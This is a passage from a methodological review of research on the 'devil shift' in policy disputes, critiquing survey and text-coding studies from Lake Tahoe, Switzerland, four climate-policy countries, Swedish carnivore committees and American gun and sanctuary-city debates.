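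A policy loss is a more plausible cause, since a court ruling doesn't depend on what the losing side thinks of the winners. But a survey done after the ruling can't show what the losers thought before it. The best test would be to question the same people before and after a decision like the one about Dryden, and see whether the losers' estimates of their opponents' influence rose more than the winners' did.

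Timing also affects how far the Lake Tahoe results apply. According to Fischer and colleagues, policy-making at the lake was highly adversarial until 1986 or 1987, and the parties negotiated a new management plan in 1987. The 1984 questionnaire recorded what people thought of each other near the height of the conflict. It can't show whether the vicious circle was still making things worse or had levelled off, and researchers had to return to the lake to learn what happened next.

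All four disputes were also unusually heated, which is presumably why researchers chose them. That makes them useful for detecting the devil shift, but they can't show how common it is across policy disputes. If misperception is just as widespread in quiet disputes about pension rules or telephone licences, bitterness can't be its main cause, but researchers would have to study quiet disputes to find out.

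The studies are difficult to compare because they lack a common benchmark. They used different questions, and Leong used a different kind of method. The opponents of privatisation in Jakarta may really have exaggerated the other side's power more than people at Lake Tahoe did, or Leong's method may have made exaggeration easier to find.

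## Comparing many policy processes at once: Switzerland and climate policy networks

The surveys at Lake Tahoe, Jakarta, Stuttgart and New York each covered one bitter dispute. Fischer and colleagues asked the same questions about nine Swiss policy decisions, chosen for their importance. As far as they knew, this was the first statistical test of the devil shift across policy areas. They found that opponents exaggerated their disagreements in most cases but did not, on average, overestimate each other's power. Both findings depend heavily on the benchmarks used.

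### Nine Swiss decisions

To choose their cases, Fischer and colleagues listed all 342 laws and constitutional amendments that the Swiss parliament dealt with between October 2001 and October 2006. They asked 187 experts on Swiss politics, including officials, journalists and professors, to rate each one's importance from 1 to 5. Eighty-seven replied, and the study covered the nine acts with the highest average ratings. These dealt with subjects such as nuclear waste, pensions and joining the Schengen area, whose members have dropped passport checks at their shared borders.

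The researchers then carried out 212 face-to-face interviews, most between February and July 2008. Each interviewee spoke for an organisation, such as a party, a trade union, a federal office or a canton. The interviewees generally already knew how the decisions had turned out, which could have affected the results in either direction. If people remember defeats best, as the theory assumes, the delay should have strengthened the devil shift. But someone who feared an opponent in 2003 and then beat it might remember that opponent as less formidable than it had seemed.

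Switzerland was meant to be a hard test because political scientists treat it as the model of a consensus democracy, where parties share power and look for agreement across ideological lines. If opponents misjudge each other even there, Fischer and colleagues argued, they probably do so more in competitive systems. But failing to find a devil shift in Switzerland wouldn't be much of a reason to rule one out in a more competitive system like the United States.

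### Sorting allies from opponents

The researchers identified coalitions in two steps, matching the requirement that members share beliefs and coordinate.

1. **Beliefs.** Interviewees went through a list of the participants and marked those whose views converged with their own organisation's and those whose views diverged. A computer program then sorted the organisations into groups, with as much agreement as possible inside each group and as much disagreement as possible between groups.
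2. **Cooperation.** Interviewees also marked the organisations they had worked with closely, and a link counted only if both sides reported it. Within each group, the researchers kept a set of organisations that cooperated either directly or through one shared partner.

This left 142 of the 212 organisations, in two to four coalitions per decision. Some coalitions were tiny. In the decision on a fund for roads and railways, one coalition had ten members and the other three were single organisations, which aren't coalitions in the ordinary sense. The ten members had only three opponents, so the opponents' view of each member was the average of at most three answers.

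### The formulas and the pension reform

In the study's notation, the two inequalities from the strict definition are:

- **Power dimension:** *Pp*(*a*→*b*) > *Pr*(*b*)
- **Malice dimension:** *BDp*(*a*→*b*) > *BDr*(*a*→*b*)

*P* is power and *BD* is belief dissimilarity, the distance between two actors' policy beliefs. The small *p* means perceived and the small *r* means real. Fischer and colleagues worked through an example from the pension reform, where the Left opposed the centre-right Radical Democratic Party.

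| Quantity | How the study measured it | Radical Democratic Party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived power | Share of opponents who called the party very influential | 1.00 |
| Real power | Share of all interviewees who did so | 0.87 |
| Perceived distance | Share of opponents who said their views diverged from the party's | 0.89 |
| Real distance | Difference in satisfaction with the outcome, as a share of the largest possible difference | 0.45 |

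The power gap is 1.00 − 0.87 = 0.13, and the disagreement gap is 0.89 − 0.45 = 0.44. Both are positive, so both count as devil shifts in the study.

To measure the real distance between two organisations, the researchers asked interviewees how satisfied they were with the solution to each of four to seven issues, on a scale from 1 (fully satisfied) to 4 (not satisfied at all). They added up the differences between the two organisations' answers and divided the total by its maximum.

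### Average results

The results below are these gaps averaged over the coalition members in each decision. Positive numbers are overestimates and negative numbers are underestimates.

| Decision | Left–right economic conflict | Power gap | Disagreement gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear energy | Yes | −0.07 | 0.24 |
| Telecommunications | Yes | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| Immigration from outside the EU | No | −0.07 | 0.09 |
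| Pensions | Yes | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Finances of the cantons | Yes | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Road and railway fund | No | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Spending cuts | Yes | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Free movement with new EU members | No | −0.11 | 0.23 |
| Schengen | No | −0.04 | 0.10 |

Three of the negative power gaps were statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance, but none of the positive ones were. The disagreement gap was significant in seven of the nine decisions, all except immigration and Schengen, and ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 in those seven.

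The averages don't support the claim that politicians overestimate their adversaries' influence, though Eawag opened its summary of the research with it. Later in the summary, Eawag calls the evidence on influence less conclusive. The pattern is closer to the one from Lake Tahoe in 1984, where the results on power were also weaker.

The interview data cover influence, cooperation, agreement and satisfaction, but not whether interviewees thought their opponents were dishonest or acting in bad faith. The disagreement gap is therefore not evidence about malice in the ordinary sense.

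### Reputation as a benchmark for power

Measuring power by reputation makes sense because participants know more than outsiders about who matters, and can take account of informal influence that doesn't appear in official documents. But the devil shift is a theory about participants misjudging each other's power, and here the benchmark is the average of their judgments, which is reliable only if their errors cancel out.

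In the pension example, all of the party's opponents called it very influential, so anyone who didn't was an ally, a neutral or the party itself. If all 23 interviewees answered the question, a score of 0.87 means that 20 named the party and three did not, so the whole "devil shift" comes from those three. The Left may have overrated the party, but it's just as possible that the Left was right and those three underrated it.

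The problem is general. If opponents make up a share *s* of the interviewees, then

power gap = (1 − *s*) × (opponents' average rating − everyone else's average rating)

The actor's actual power doesn't appear in this formula at all. Suppose an organisation's true power is 0.6, and half the interviewees are opponents and half are allies:

| Opponents' rating | Allies' rating | "Real" power | Measured gap | What happened |
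| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 | Opponents overrated it |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 | Allies underrated it |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Both overrated it |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | Both overrated it, allies more |

In the last row, opponents overestimate the organisation's power by 0.2, but the study would record an underestimate. The three significant negative results in Switzerland therefore show that people rated their opponents' power lower than the other participants did, not that they underestimated it. An angel shift, with allies exaggerating each other's influence, could produce that result even if there was also a strong devil shift.

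The measure also has a ceiling of 1. The Radical Democrats already scored 0.87, so their opponents could not have overrated them by more than 0.13, while an organisation that scored 0.20 could be overrated by up to 0.80. This makes it harder to detect a devil shift aimed at powerful actors, whom people would most plausibly fear.

The alternatives to reputation also have problems. A researcher could measure power by formal authority, but a committee chair may do whatever a lobbyist suggests. She could instead count how often each organisation got what it wanted, but a group would then look powerful if it wanted what parliament was going to do anyway. Combining all three measures would probably be better than using any one of them, because if opponents overrated an actor by all three, it would be hard to attribute the result to the choice of measure.

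### Comparing a yes or no with a scale

The measure of disagreement has a more serious flaw, because the perceived distance and the real distance are on different scales. Each opponent's perception is a yes-or-no answer, while the real distance can be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose a trade union and a party rate their satisfaction with five issues in a pension reform. Their ratings can differ by at most 3 points per issue, or 15 in total. They differ by 3 points on one issue, 2 on another, 1 on each of two more and 0 on the last, which makes 7 points and a real distance of 7/15, or 0.47. When the interviewer asks whether its views diverged from the party's, the union correctly says yes, which counts as 1. The disagreement gap is then 1 - 0.47 = 0.53, even if the union knows the party's position on all five issues exactly.

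Averaging over many opponents doesn't solve this. The real distance between the Radical Democrats and the Left was 0.45, so the gap could be zero only if 45 percent of the party's opponents said they disagreed with it and the other 55 percent said they didn't. It would be strange for opponents to say they didn't disagree, especially in this study, because the researchers used answers to that same question to identify opponents.

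A positive gap is therefore almost guaranteed unless the real distance is very large, so we would expect roughly the same significant results in the seven decisions even if interviewees knew exactly where their opponents stood.

The measure of real distance is also doubtful, because it compares how satisfied two organisations were with the outcome, not what they wanted. Fischer and colleagues assumed that equally satisfied organisations had similar beliefs. But if unions want people to retire at 62, employers want 66, and both are "rather unsatisfied" when parliament settles on 64, the real distance between them on this issue is measured as zero. If each then calls the other an opponent, the study counts that as exaggeration, even though they wanted opposite things.

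This undermines the claim that Switzerland was a hard test. Compromises tend to leave both sides about equally satisfied, which makes real disagreement look small and perceived disagreement look exaggerated. A country known for compromise might therefore be an easy place to find a devil shift with this measure.

In a better test, the union would guess how satisfied the party was with each issue, and researchers would compare the guess with the party's own answer. The two ratings would be on the same scale, and a union that guessed accurately would score zero.

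Given the findings from other disputes, the Swiss organisations' views of each other were probably exaggerated to some extent. But the study can't show how much of the 0.21 to 0.40 was exaggeration, or whether any of it was.

### Which actors opponents misjudge

Comparisons between actors should be more reliable than the averages. If the measure inflates everyone's disagreement gap by the same amount, the inflation cancels out when you compare one gap with another. Fischer and colleagues made these comparisons with a multilevel regression, which analyzes several variables together and lets each decision have its own baseline. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets and an asterisk for statistical significance.

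| Factor | Effect on power gap | Effect on disagreement gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political party | 0.10 (0.03)* | 0.11 (0.03)* |
| Interest group | 0.05 (0.03) | 0.10 (0.03)* |
| Power of the actor | −0.01 (0.05) | 0.26 (0.05)* |
| Venue shopping | 0.94 (0.23)* | 0.74 (0.49) |
| Socioeconomic conflict | 0.10 (0.03)* | 0.16 (0.06)* |

The comparison group for parties and interest groups is mainly state actors, with a few cantons and scientific experts. With these coefficients and the model's starting levels (−0.47 and −0.35), you can work out what it predicts for the Radical Democrats in the pension reform, where the venue-shopping score was 0.45:

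- **Power gap:** −0.47 + 0.10 − (0.01 × 0.87) + (0.94 × 0.45) + 0.10 ≈ 0.14
- **Disagreement gap:** −0.35 + 0.11 + (0.26 × 0.87) + (0.74 × 0.45) + 0.16 ≈ 0.48

The party's measured gaps were 0.13 and 0.44, so the model predicts this case well. For a federal office with the same reputation in the same reform, it predicts gaps of 0.04 and 0.37.

Of the actor-level effects, an actor's own power has the largest coefficient. On the disagreement dimension, the gap is 0.26 higher for an organisation that everyone calls influential than for one that nobody does. Fischer and colleagues suggest that powerful actors are the main targets of their opponents' criticism. Another explanation may be that interviewees were more likely to have opinions about well-known organisations. When sorting actors into coalitions, the researchers coded a neutral relation as 0, which in the disagreement measure stands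 for similar beliefs. If they also coded neutral answers as 0 in that measure, an obscure opponent that interviewees had no view about would seem to share their beliefs.

Of the two factors that describe the decision rather than the actor, only socioeconomic conflict has a significant effect on both dimensions. This fits the argument that left and right have had decades to form hardened views of each other. But economic disputes are often about amounts, such as a retirement age or a budget cut, where it's easy to compromise, so comparing satisfaction would understate real disagreement the most in these cases. The argument may still be right, and the power result partly supports it because that measure doesn't use satisfaction.

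Venue shopping has the largest coefficients, but only because of its units. The score ran from 0.28 for nuclear energy to 0.48 for the road and railway fund, so moving across the whole range adds 0.94 × 0.20, or about 0.19, to the power gap, which is still a substantial effect. The score is the average share of non-state participants who took part in each stage of preparing a bill before it reached parliament. A high score could therefore mean that frustrated groups were trying every available venue, or that the government had invited nearly everyone to its committees, which sounds more like inclusion than venue shopping. Fischer and colleagues admit that the score doesn't show what any particular actor did, but consider it an acceptable substitute.

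With only nine decisions, the results for venue shopping and type of conflict are also fragile. Each effect disappears if you leave the other variable out of the model. The researchers warn that so few cases can make such effects look more certain than they are. When they ran a different kind of regression as a check, venue shopping had a significant effect on the disagreement gap too, but they preferred the more cautious result.

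### Can officials mediate?

Fischer and colleagues conclude that state actors could mediate between coalitions because the devil shift affects them less, though the regressions only partly support this. In Eawag's summary, Fischer describes state actors as potentially "neutral and credible mediators".

Each score in the regressions is an average of what an actor's opponents thought of it. When Fischer and colleagues write that parties "suffer" more from the devil shift, they mean that opponents misjudge parties more. A low score for a federal office means that its opponents see it fairly accurately, or at least more accurately than they see a party. That might make the office credible as a mediator, but a mediator also has to understand what both sides want, and the regressions don't measure how accurately officials see anyone else.

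The same mismatch affects the reasoning behind the prediction. Parties and interest groups have a motive to exaggerate their enemies' power, which should make them misjudge others. That motive doesn't explain why others would misjudge them, except to the extent that a party's opponents are mostly other parties and interest groups.

Katz, by contrast, studied which actors in New York misperceived their opponents and found that losing and holding extreme beliefs were the best predictors. The researchers could have used the Swiss interviews to answer the same question by averaging each actor's errors about its opponents, instead of the opponents' errors about each actor, and then checking whether officials made smaller errors. The problems with the benchmarks would remain, but the result would at least be about the actors who misperceive.

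Mediators don't have to be neutral officials. Ingold and Varone, in *Treating Policy Brokers Seriously*, studied Swiss climate policy between 1990 and 2008 and identified two brokers, a public administration and a political party, that both acted out of strategic interest. A party can apparently mediate when a deal suits it, even though parties are among the actors that opponents misjudge most.

### Climate policy in four countries

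The Swiss study compared many subjects in one country, whereas *The Devil Shift and Brokerage Roles*, a conference paper by Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila, compared climate policy in Finland, Sweden, Germany and Japan. Satoh's entry in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, lists a journal article that followed in 2022, *Of devils, angels and brokers*, with Christopher Weible as a fourth author.

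The conference paper covers only perceptions of influence. The researchers surveyed the most important organisations in each country's climate policy and asked which others they considered influential. They argued that earlier studies had trouble finding significant effects because the devil shift and the angel shift can cancel each other out, as in the invented example where opponents and allies both overrate an organisation.

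Their solution has two parts. One is a measure of overestimation that uses the chi-square test, which compares observed counts with the counts you'd expect if two things were unrelated. In a survey like this, the expected value for one organisation naming another is

(number that *a* names × number that name *b*) ÷ total number of namings

Suppose 40 organisations name others as influential 400 times in total, and 20 of them name the steel federation. For an environmental group that names only five organisations, the federation's expected value is 5 × 20 ÷ 400 = 0.25. If the group names the federation, the excess is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. For a group that names 16 organisations, including the federation, the expected value is 0.8 and the excess is only 0.2. Unlike a simple comparison with the average, this method adjusts for respondents who think everyone is influential.

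The other part treats opposition as a matter of degree. The researchers combined each organisation's answers on climate policy into a single position and calculated the difference between every pair of organisations. An organisation can then be mostly an opponent and slightly an ally, and overestimating its power counts mostly as a devil shift and slightly as an angel shift. This avoids dividing the organisations into coalitions, some of which might have only one member.

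Gronow and colleagues wanted to know whether the devil shift depends on an opponent's position in the network of contacts. They expected it to be strongest towards "gatekeepers", opponents who connect a respondent to other opponents it has no direct contact with. For example, an environmental group might deal with the steel federation, which deals with carmakers and power companies that the group never meets.

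They tested this with QAP regression. Ordinary regression assumes that observations are independent, but one organisation's answers about 40 others clearly aren't. QAP handles this by shuffling the organisations' labels many times and checking how often the shuffled data produce an effect as large as the real one. In all four countries, respondents overestimated opponents' influence more when those opponents were gatekeepers.

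Gronow and colleagues conclude that the devil shift involves three parties rather than two. That would explain why a study that averages over all opponents, as the Swiss one did, might find little overestimation of power. If people overrate a few well-connected opponents and judge the rest accurately, the average overestimation will be small.

The result is more convincing because it holds in four quite different countries. But the chi-square measure uses reputation as its benchmark, so it doesn't separate respondents who overrate a gatekeeper from those who know it better than others do. A federation that controls access to the carmakers and power companies may be more influential than it appears to groups that don't deal with it, and an environmental group that has to go through it would notice this first. Causation could also run the other way, since lobbyists seek out opponents they already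 think are influential.

The gatekeeper result also complicates the idea that misperception comes from a lack of contact. The environmental group in the example overrates an opponent it deals with regularly. If its judgment is wrong, that may be because it never meets the companies and can only guess their strength from what the federation tells it.

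## Repeated surveys: whether the misperception fades when opponents work together

If conflict and misperception reinforce each other, people who start working with their opponents should come to see them more accurately. Researchers tested this by repeating surveys at Lake Tahoe and on the Swedish carnivore committees, with conflicting results. At Lake Tahoe, fewer people showed the devil shift after a bitter fight gave way to cooperation. In Sweden, hunters and conservationists who sat on the same committees rated each other's power about the same in 2017 as in 2013.

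So much changed at Lake Tahoe that it's hard to say what caused the improvement there, and the Swedish samples were too small to rule out an improvement.

### Lake Tahoe after the 1987 plan

Weible, Siddiki and Pierce (2011) compared surveys of people involved in managing the lake, taken before and after the parties negotiated the 1987 plan. Fischer and colleagues, summarising the study, report that the surveys dated from 1984, 1990 and 2004 and that fewer participants showed the devil shift over time. They attribute this partly to the more cooperative policymaking that followed the plan.

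Their summary gives the direction of the change but not its size. The date of the last survey is also uncertain. Weible and Sabatier used questionnaires from 1984 and 2001 for their study of beliefs at the lake, so there may have been separate surveys in 2001 and 2004, or one of the dates may be wrong. Either way, the first and last surveys were at least 17 years apart.

Many participants will have retired or moved on in that time, and it isn't clear how many of the same people answered each survey. Weible and Sabatier warn that turnover might explain the changes they found in people's beliefs, and it could explain a fall in the devil shift too. Suppose 54 of 90 participants showed it in 1984, and newcomers then replaced 60 of the 90:

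| | People | Share showing the devil shift | Number showing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining veterans | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Newcomers | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Total | 90 | 40% | 36 |

The share falls from 60 to 40 percent, although none of the veterans has changed their mind. Collaboration may still have contributed to the drop, since people who enjoy conflict may lose interest when meetings replace it. But it would have done so by changing who took part, not by teaching opponents to understand each other.

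Between the surveys, the 1987 plan was followed by another effort to bring opponents together. *The Lake Tahoe Collaborative Partnership*, by McDavitt, describes a meeting in the summer of 1997 where politicians from all levels of government, interest groups and citizens met to decide the lake's future. The plan is a good candidate for the cause if most of the improvement came before 1990, but the meeting is at least as good a candidate if most of it came later. Fischer and colleagues don't report when the improvement happened.

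Perceptions would probably have improved somewhat anyway, because the first survey came near the height of the conflict and few disputes stay that bitter for 20 years.

Weible and Sabatier found that some of the coalitions' beliefs about water quality had converged by 2001. But when researchers measure malice as exaggerated disagreement, convergence doesn't automatically reduce it. If two coalitions move from 6 points apart to 4, but each still thinks they are 8 points apart, the exaggeration has doubled from 2 points to 4. People also have to notice that the other side has moved, which is presumably easier if they meet.

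Shared research probably doesn't explain why the coalitions grew closer. Weible and Sabatier found that participants were no more likely to rely on science-based beliefs under the collaborative system than under the adversarial one.

### The Swedish committees

The Swedish government set up the committees to make carnivore policy more legitimate. Each has 14 to 16 members, and the county governor chairs it. Nilsson and colleagues repeated their 2013 survey in 2017, and the response rate rose from 62 to 71 percent. They expected members to overrate their opponents' power less after four more years of meetings.

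The table gives results for the central management area, which covers eight regions, including Stockholm and Uppsala. The figures are the percentage of each coalition's members who named each interest as the most powerful influence on Swedish carnivore policy. As in the north, members could name more than one.

| Interest named | Hunting coalition, 2013 (27 people) | Hunting coalition, 2017 (33 people) | Conservation coalition, 2013 (13 people) | Conservation coalition, 2017 (18 people) |
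| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 26% | 9% | 85% | 78% |
| Nature conservation | 74% | 52% | 38% | 11% |
| Government agencies | 0% | 88% | 0% | 50% |

In both years, each coalition was far more likely to name its opponents than itself. Nilsson and colleagues tested whether each coalition's view of its opponents' power had changed and found no significant difference in any of the three areas. They concluded that taking part in the committees had not reduced the devil shift.

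The largest change was in how people saw the government. Almost nobody named government agencies in 2013, but at least half of every coalition did in 2017. Nilsson and colleagues explain this by the centralisation of Swedish carnivore policy, in which national authorities set the overall goals and make the final decisions on population levels. But the policy was already centralised in 2013, so this explanation works only if members took several years to notice. They may have, since earlier research on the committees found that members had less influence than they had hoped for when they joined. If so, members learned something about the government's power by serving on the committees, but not much about each other's.

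### How much the Swedish results can support

In the central area, the share of the hunting coalition who named conservation fell from 20 people out of 27 to 17 out of 33, a drop of 23 percentage points. If the two surveys are treated as separate samples, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 46. The drop isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that nothing changed, because the data are compatible with both no improvement and a very large one.

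The other coalitions were mostly smaller, and nearly all of the changes were in the same direction:

| Coalition | Named their opponents, 2013 | Named their opponents, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Northern hunting | 18 of 21 (86%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Central hunting | 20 of 27 (74%) | 17 of 33 (52%) |
| Southern hunting | 25 of 34 (74%) | 26 of 38 (68%) |
| Northern conservation | 8 of 9 (89%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
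| Central conservation | 11 of 13 (85%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Southern conservation | 8 of 8 (100%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |

The share fell in five of the six coalitions, and the exception had only six members in 2017. In the three hunting coalitions combined, it fell from 77 to 64 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the conservation coalitions, it fell only slightly, from 90 to 87 percent.

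Nilsson and colleagues acknowledge that their small samples make it easier to miss a real change. They still call the finding robust because it holds for both coalitions in all three areas. But six small samples that each fail to detect a change aren't good evidence that none occurred, even together, especially when five of them show differences in the same direction.

The test they used makes this problem worse. McNemar's test compares people's answers with their own earlier answers and counts only those who switched. The exact version can't produce a significant result at the usual 5 percent level unless at least six people switch, all in the same direction. All eight members of the southern conservation coalition named hunting in 2013, so at least six of them would have had to stop naming it. In the north, the changes were so small that Nilsson and colleagues couldn't run the test.

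The test also requires the same people to answer both surveys, and the article doesn't report how many did. The coalitions had some turnover. For example, at least six of the 14 southern conservationists in 2017 were not in that coalition in 2013.

The study defines the devil shift as the difference between the two coalitions' answers. By that definition, the devil shift over hunting's power grew in the central area, from 59 points to 69. Both sides named hunting less often in 2017, but the share fell further among the hunters. The devil shift shrank, however, if it is measured by how often people named their opponents.

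An independent benchmark of power might have settled which coalition was right. Nilsson and colleagues didn't have one, but they could have made a rough one from their own survey. About 190 members replied in 2013, and about 110 belonged to the two coalitions, which leaves roughly 75 or 80 in neither. If most of that group had named conservation and few had named hunting, that would have been some evidence that the hunters were right and the conservationists wrong. Neutral participants can be wrong too, as in the Swiss study, but they have less reason to be wrong in a particular direction.

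The survey also did not measure whether people thought their opponents were malicious. Working together might change people's views of their opponents' motives more than their views of their opponents' power. A conservationist who has spent four years sitting opposite the same hunter may well decide that he is honest but still believe that hunters run Swedish carnivore policy, and the survey would record no change in her views.

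### Beliefs against identity

The Swedish study's other main claim, that shared beliefs predict the devil shift better than shared identity does, is even weaker. Nilsson and colleagues built each coalition in two ways. Both versions included an interest's official representatives and members who worked with it, but the first required those members to share its views and the second required them to identify with it. They compared the two versions using the chi-square statistic, which is larger when the coalitions' answers differ more.

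The belief version had the higher value in seven of twelve comparisons (four of six in 2013 and three of six in 2017). If the two versions were equally good, the belief version would still have the higher value in seven or more comparisons about 39 percent of the time. The two versions are also highly correlated (0.77).

Chi-square grows with the number of people as well as with the size of a difference. If the central coalitions of 2013 had been twice as large and given the same percentages, the value for hunting's power would have risen from 12.2 to 24.4. One version of a coalition could therefore produce a higher chi-square than another just by having more members. The Swedish survey is compatible with beliefs mattering more than identity, but it provides almost no evidence that they do.

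### Trust in watershed partnerships

Leach and Sabatier's study of watershed negotiations asked what makes opponents trust each other. Fischer and colleagues date this research to between 1999 and 2003. The US Environmental Protection Agency helped fund it, and the agency's project description, *When Do Stakeholder Negotiations Work?*, gives the original plan as a study of about 100 local negotiations, with a postal survey of 30 to 40 participants in each. *Are trust and social capital the keys to success?* (2005), a companion chapter, covers 76 of the negotiating groups, known as watershed partnerships.

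Leach and Sabatier found that the absence of a devil shift, agreement on policy beliefs, and a general tendency to trust people were important predictors of trust. Overall, hypotheses from social psychology did at least as well as those based on rational choice.

But they defined the devil shift as the belief that one's opponents have more power than one's allies, and that belief may be correct. Suppose a farmer rates the environmental groups in her partnership at 7 out of 10 for power and the other farmers at 4. She counts as showing the devil shift even if both ratings are right. She also has good reason to be wary, because a stronger opponent can break an agreement more safely than a weaker one. Some of the link between trust and the devil shift may therefore come from people judging their situation correctly.

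The finding also applies only to people who took part in the partnerships. *Collaborative public management and democracy* studied a random sample of 76 partnerships in the same two states and found that many lacked key stakeholders. Representation was generally balanced, but national and statewide advocacy groups were absent from most partnerships. Professional campaigners seem especially likely to see their opponents as frightening, so a survey of participants could find plenty of trust in a partnership while the harshest critics on both sides stayed away.

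### Why Lake Tahoe and Sweden might differ

The two sets of repeated surveys didn't really test the same thing. At Lake Tahoe, the first survey came before the parties began to cooperate. In Sweden, Nilsson and colleagues compared the fourth year of collaboration with the eighth. If the committees reduced the misperception early on, the first survey, in 2013, came too late to detect it. They can't have reduced it very much, given how strongly each side still believed that the other was in charge, but nobody knows what the figures were in 2008.

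Nilsson and colleagues suggest that their study may have been too short, since trust takes time to build. The Lake Tahoe surveys covered a period at least four times as long. But time alone is a weak explanation, because coalitions at Lake Tahoe had been fighting since 1969 without coming to understand each other, so time probably helps only if something else has improved.

The Swedish committees develop regional management plans, but these have to follow national ones, and the committees don't have the final say on how many animals each region should have. Because members can't settle that main question, they have less reason to learn what their opponents would accept. They can also keep blaming the other side's influence in Stockholm for decisions they dislike. The survey asked about power over carnivore policy in Sweden as a whole, so a member could have formed an accurate view of the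 people on her own committee without changing her answer.

This explanation fits the sharp rise in the number of people who named government agencies, but it doesn't explain why so many of them also kept naming their opponents.

**A negotiated settlement.** The parties at Lake Tahoe negotiated a plan, while the Swedish government created the committees without first settling the dispute between hunters and conservationists. A settlement gives people information that meetings may not. In the earlier wolf example, a deal at 55 would have shown the hunters that they had misjudged the conservationists. A signed agreement is also harder to dismiss as a tactic than a friendly remark.

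But the two sides at Lake Tahoe may have begun to judge each other more accurately before 1987, which would have made the plan possible. Leach and Sabatier's results also count slightly against the idea that the plan made these judgments more accurate, since trust depended less on a partnership's record of reaching agreements than on whether people thought the process was fair.

Turnover among members had much longer to take effect at Lake Tahoe than in Sweden. It should also matter more where a conflict is cooling, because newcomers then join without memories of the worst years. In Sweden the underlying dispute continued, so a new member nominated by a hunting organisation would probably arrive with much the same view of conservationists as the previous member.

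Swedish law reserves committee seats for particular interests, and the organisations concerned nominate their own representatives. They have little reason to choose someone known for seeing the other side's point of view. People who join a voluntary partnership, by contrast, already think talking is worthwhile. The Swedish committees are therefore a harder test of collaboration, but also a more realistic one for bitter disputes, where the people who most need to understand their opponents are often the least willing to meet them.

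The settlement and turnover seem the most likely reasons for the improvement at Lake Tahoe, and the committees' limited authority is a plausible reason why Sweden saw no clear improvement. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey people before a forum opens, follow the same people for about a decade, including those who leave, and survey a comparison group who never join. They would need to ask about motives as well as power.

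## Evidence from what coalitions say and write about each other

Surveys depend on busy people agreeing to answer questions, sometimes years after the events. Press releases, speeches and campaign emails are easier to collect, and each one has a date. Researchers using the Narrative Policy Framework count the heroes and villains in these texts. The counts show that some coalitions vilify people much more than others do, but they can't by themselves show that anyone has misjudged an opponent.

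### How the score works

In the framework's terms, a hero promises to solve a problem, a villain causes harm and a victim suffers it. Coders read each document, count the characters in each role and calculate

(own coalition as hero − opposing coalition as villain) ÷ (own coalition as hero + opposing coalition as villain)

The score runs from −1 to +1. Researchers call a negative score a devil shift and a positive one an angel shift. The formula first appeared in 2013 with a misprint, according to *Sanctuary Cities, Focusing Events, and the Solidarity Shift* (Smith-Walter, Fritz and O'Doherty, 2022). Heikkila and colleagues published the corrected wording a year later, after checking it with Shanahan.

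Suppose a gun control group issues a press release after a shooting. It presents its own coalition as a hero three times, the gun lobby as a villain three times and the gunman as a villain six times. If only the two coalitions are counted, the score is (3 − 3) ÷ (3 + 3) = 0. But Smith-Walter and colleagues count every hero and every villain, which gives (3 − 9) ÷ (3 + 9) = −0.5. The press release now seems to contain a strong devil shift, but only because the count includes the gunman, who isn't an opponent in the policy debate. Other researchers divide by the total number of characters, including victims, which pulls the score towards zero. Scores from different studies therefore aren't always comparable.

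Heikkila and colleagues pointed out that no version of the score measures power. A villain who controls the legislature counts the same as one with no influence.

### Gun policy groups

Merry avoided this problem in her 2019 study by scoring strength separately. She analysed emails and press releases from two gun control and two gun rights organisations. She found both shifts, but the angel shift was more common. This is surprising because the framework predicts plenty of devil shift in intractable disputes, and the dispute over American gun policy is among the most intractable.

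She also found opponents portrayed as wicked but weak, which she calls the "devil diminished". The standard score would count this portrayal as a devil shift. It would not meet the strict definition, because a group that sincerely held this view would not be overestimating its opponent's power and might be underestimating it.

Researchers disagree about which side of the gun debate vilifies the other more. According to Smith-Walter and colleagues, the gun control groups in Merry's 2019 study used both shifts more than the gun rights groups did. In her earlier analysis of 10,000 tweets, the Brady Campaign, a gun control group, scored 0.15 and the National Rifle Association scored −0.04, both near the middle of the scale. But a 2016 study by Smith-Walter and others found a larger devil shift in the National Rifle Association's narratives than in the Brady Campaign's. The findings may differ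 partly because the studies used different kinds of text, since people write differently for members, journalists and Twitter.

Portrayals in the 2019 study also varied significantly with the purpose of the message. Smith-Walter and colleagues report that, in Merry's work, fundraising messages relied more on the angel shift and calls for political action relied more on the devil shift. This is evidence against the idea that fundraisers gain most from describing a frightening enemy. Donors may prefer to hear that a group gets results, while people asked to call a senator need a reason to act quickly.

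### After a shocking event

Smith-Walter and colleagues tested whether a violent event makes coalitions vilify each other more. They studied the American debate about sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal deportation efforts. In July 2015, Kathryn Steinle was shot dead in San Francisco, a sanctuary city, and the man accused of killing her was an undocumented immigrant. Opponents of sanctuary policies, including Donald Trump, took up the case.

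The researchers coded 164 documents published by newspapers and interest groups between 2010 and 2017. The 66 that opposed sanctuary policies scored an average of −0.50, and the 64 that supported them scored an average of −0.08. The opponents' score did not change significantly after the shooting, but their choice of heroes did. Trump appeared as a hero in none of their narratives before the shooting and in 23 percent afterward, while state officials almost disappeared from the role.

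The score of −0.50 is hard to interpret as hostility towards the other coalition. Before 2017, the opponents' most common villains were sanctuary jurisdictions (in 93 percent of narratives), undocumented immigrants (84 percent) and criminals (77 percent). Sanctuary jurisdictions are clearly on the other side of the policy conflict, but most criminals are not part of the coalition that supports sanctuary laws.

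The score can also miss large changes. In January 2017, President Trump issued an executive order against sanctuary cities, which was a victory for their opponents. The number of villains in the opponents' narratives then fell from an average of 5.5 to 2.9. But the narratives also had fewer heroes and victims, so the balance between heroes and villains changed much less:

| Opponents of sanctuary policies | Before the order | After the order |
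| --- | --- | --- |
| Heroes per narrative | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Villains per narrative | 5.5 | 2.9 |
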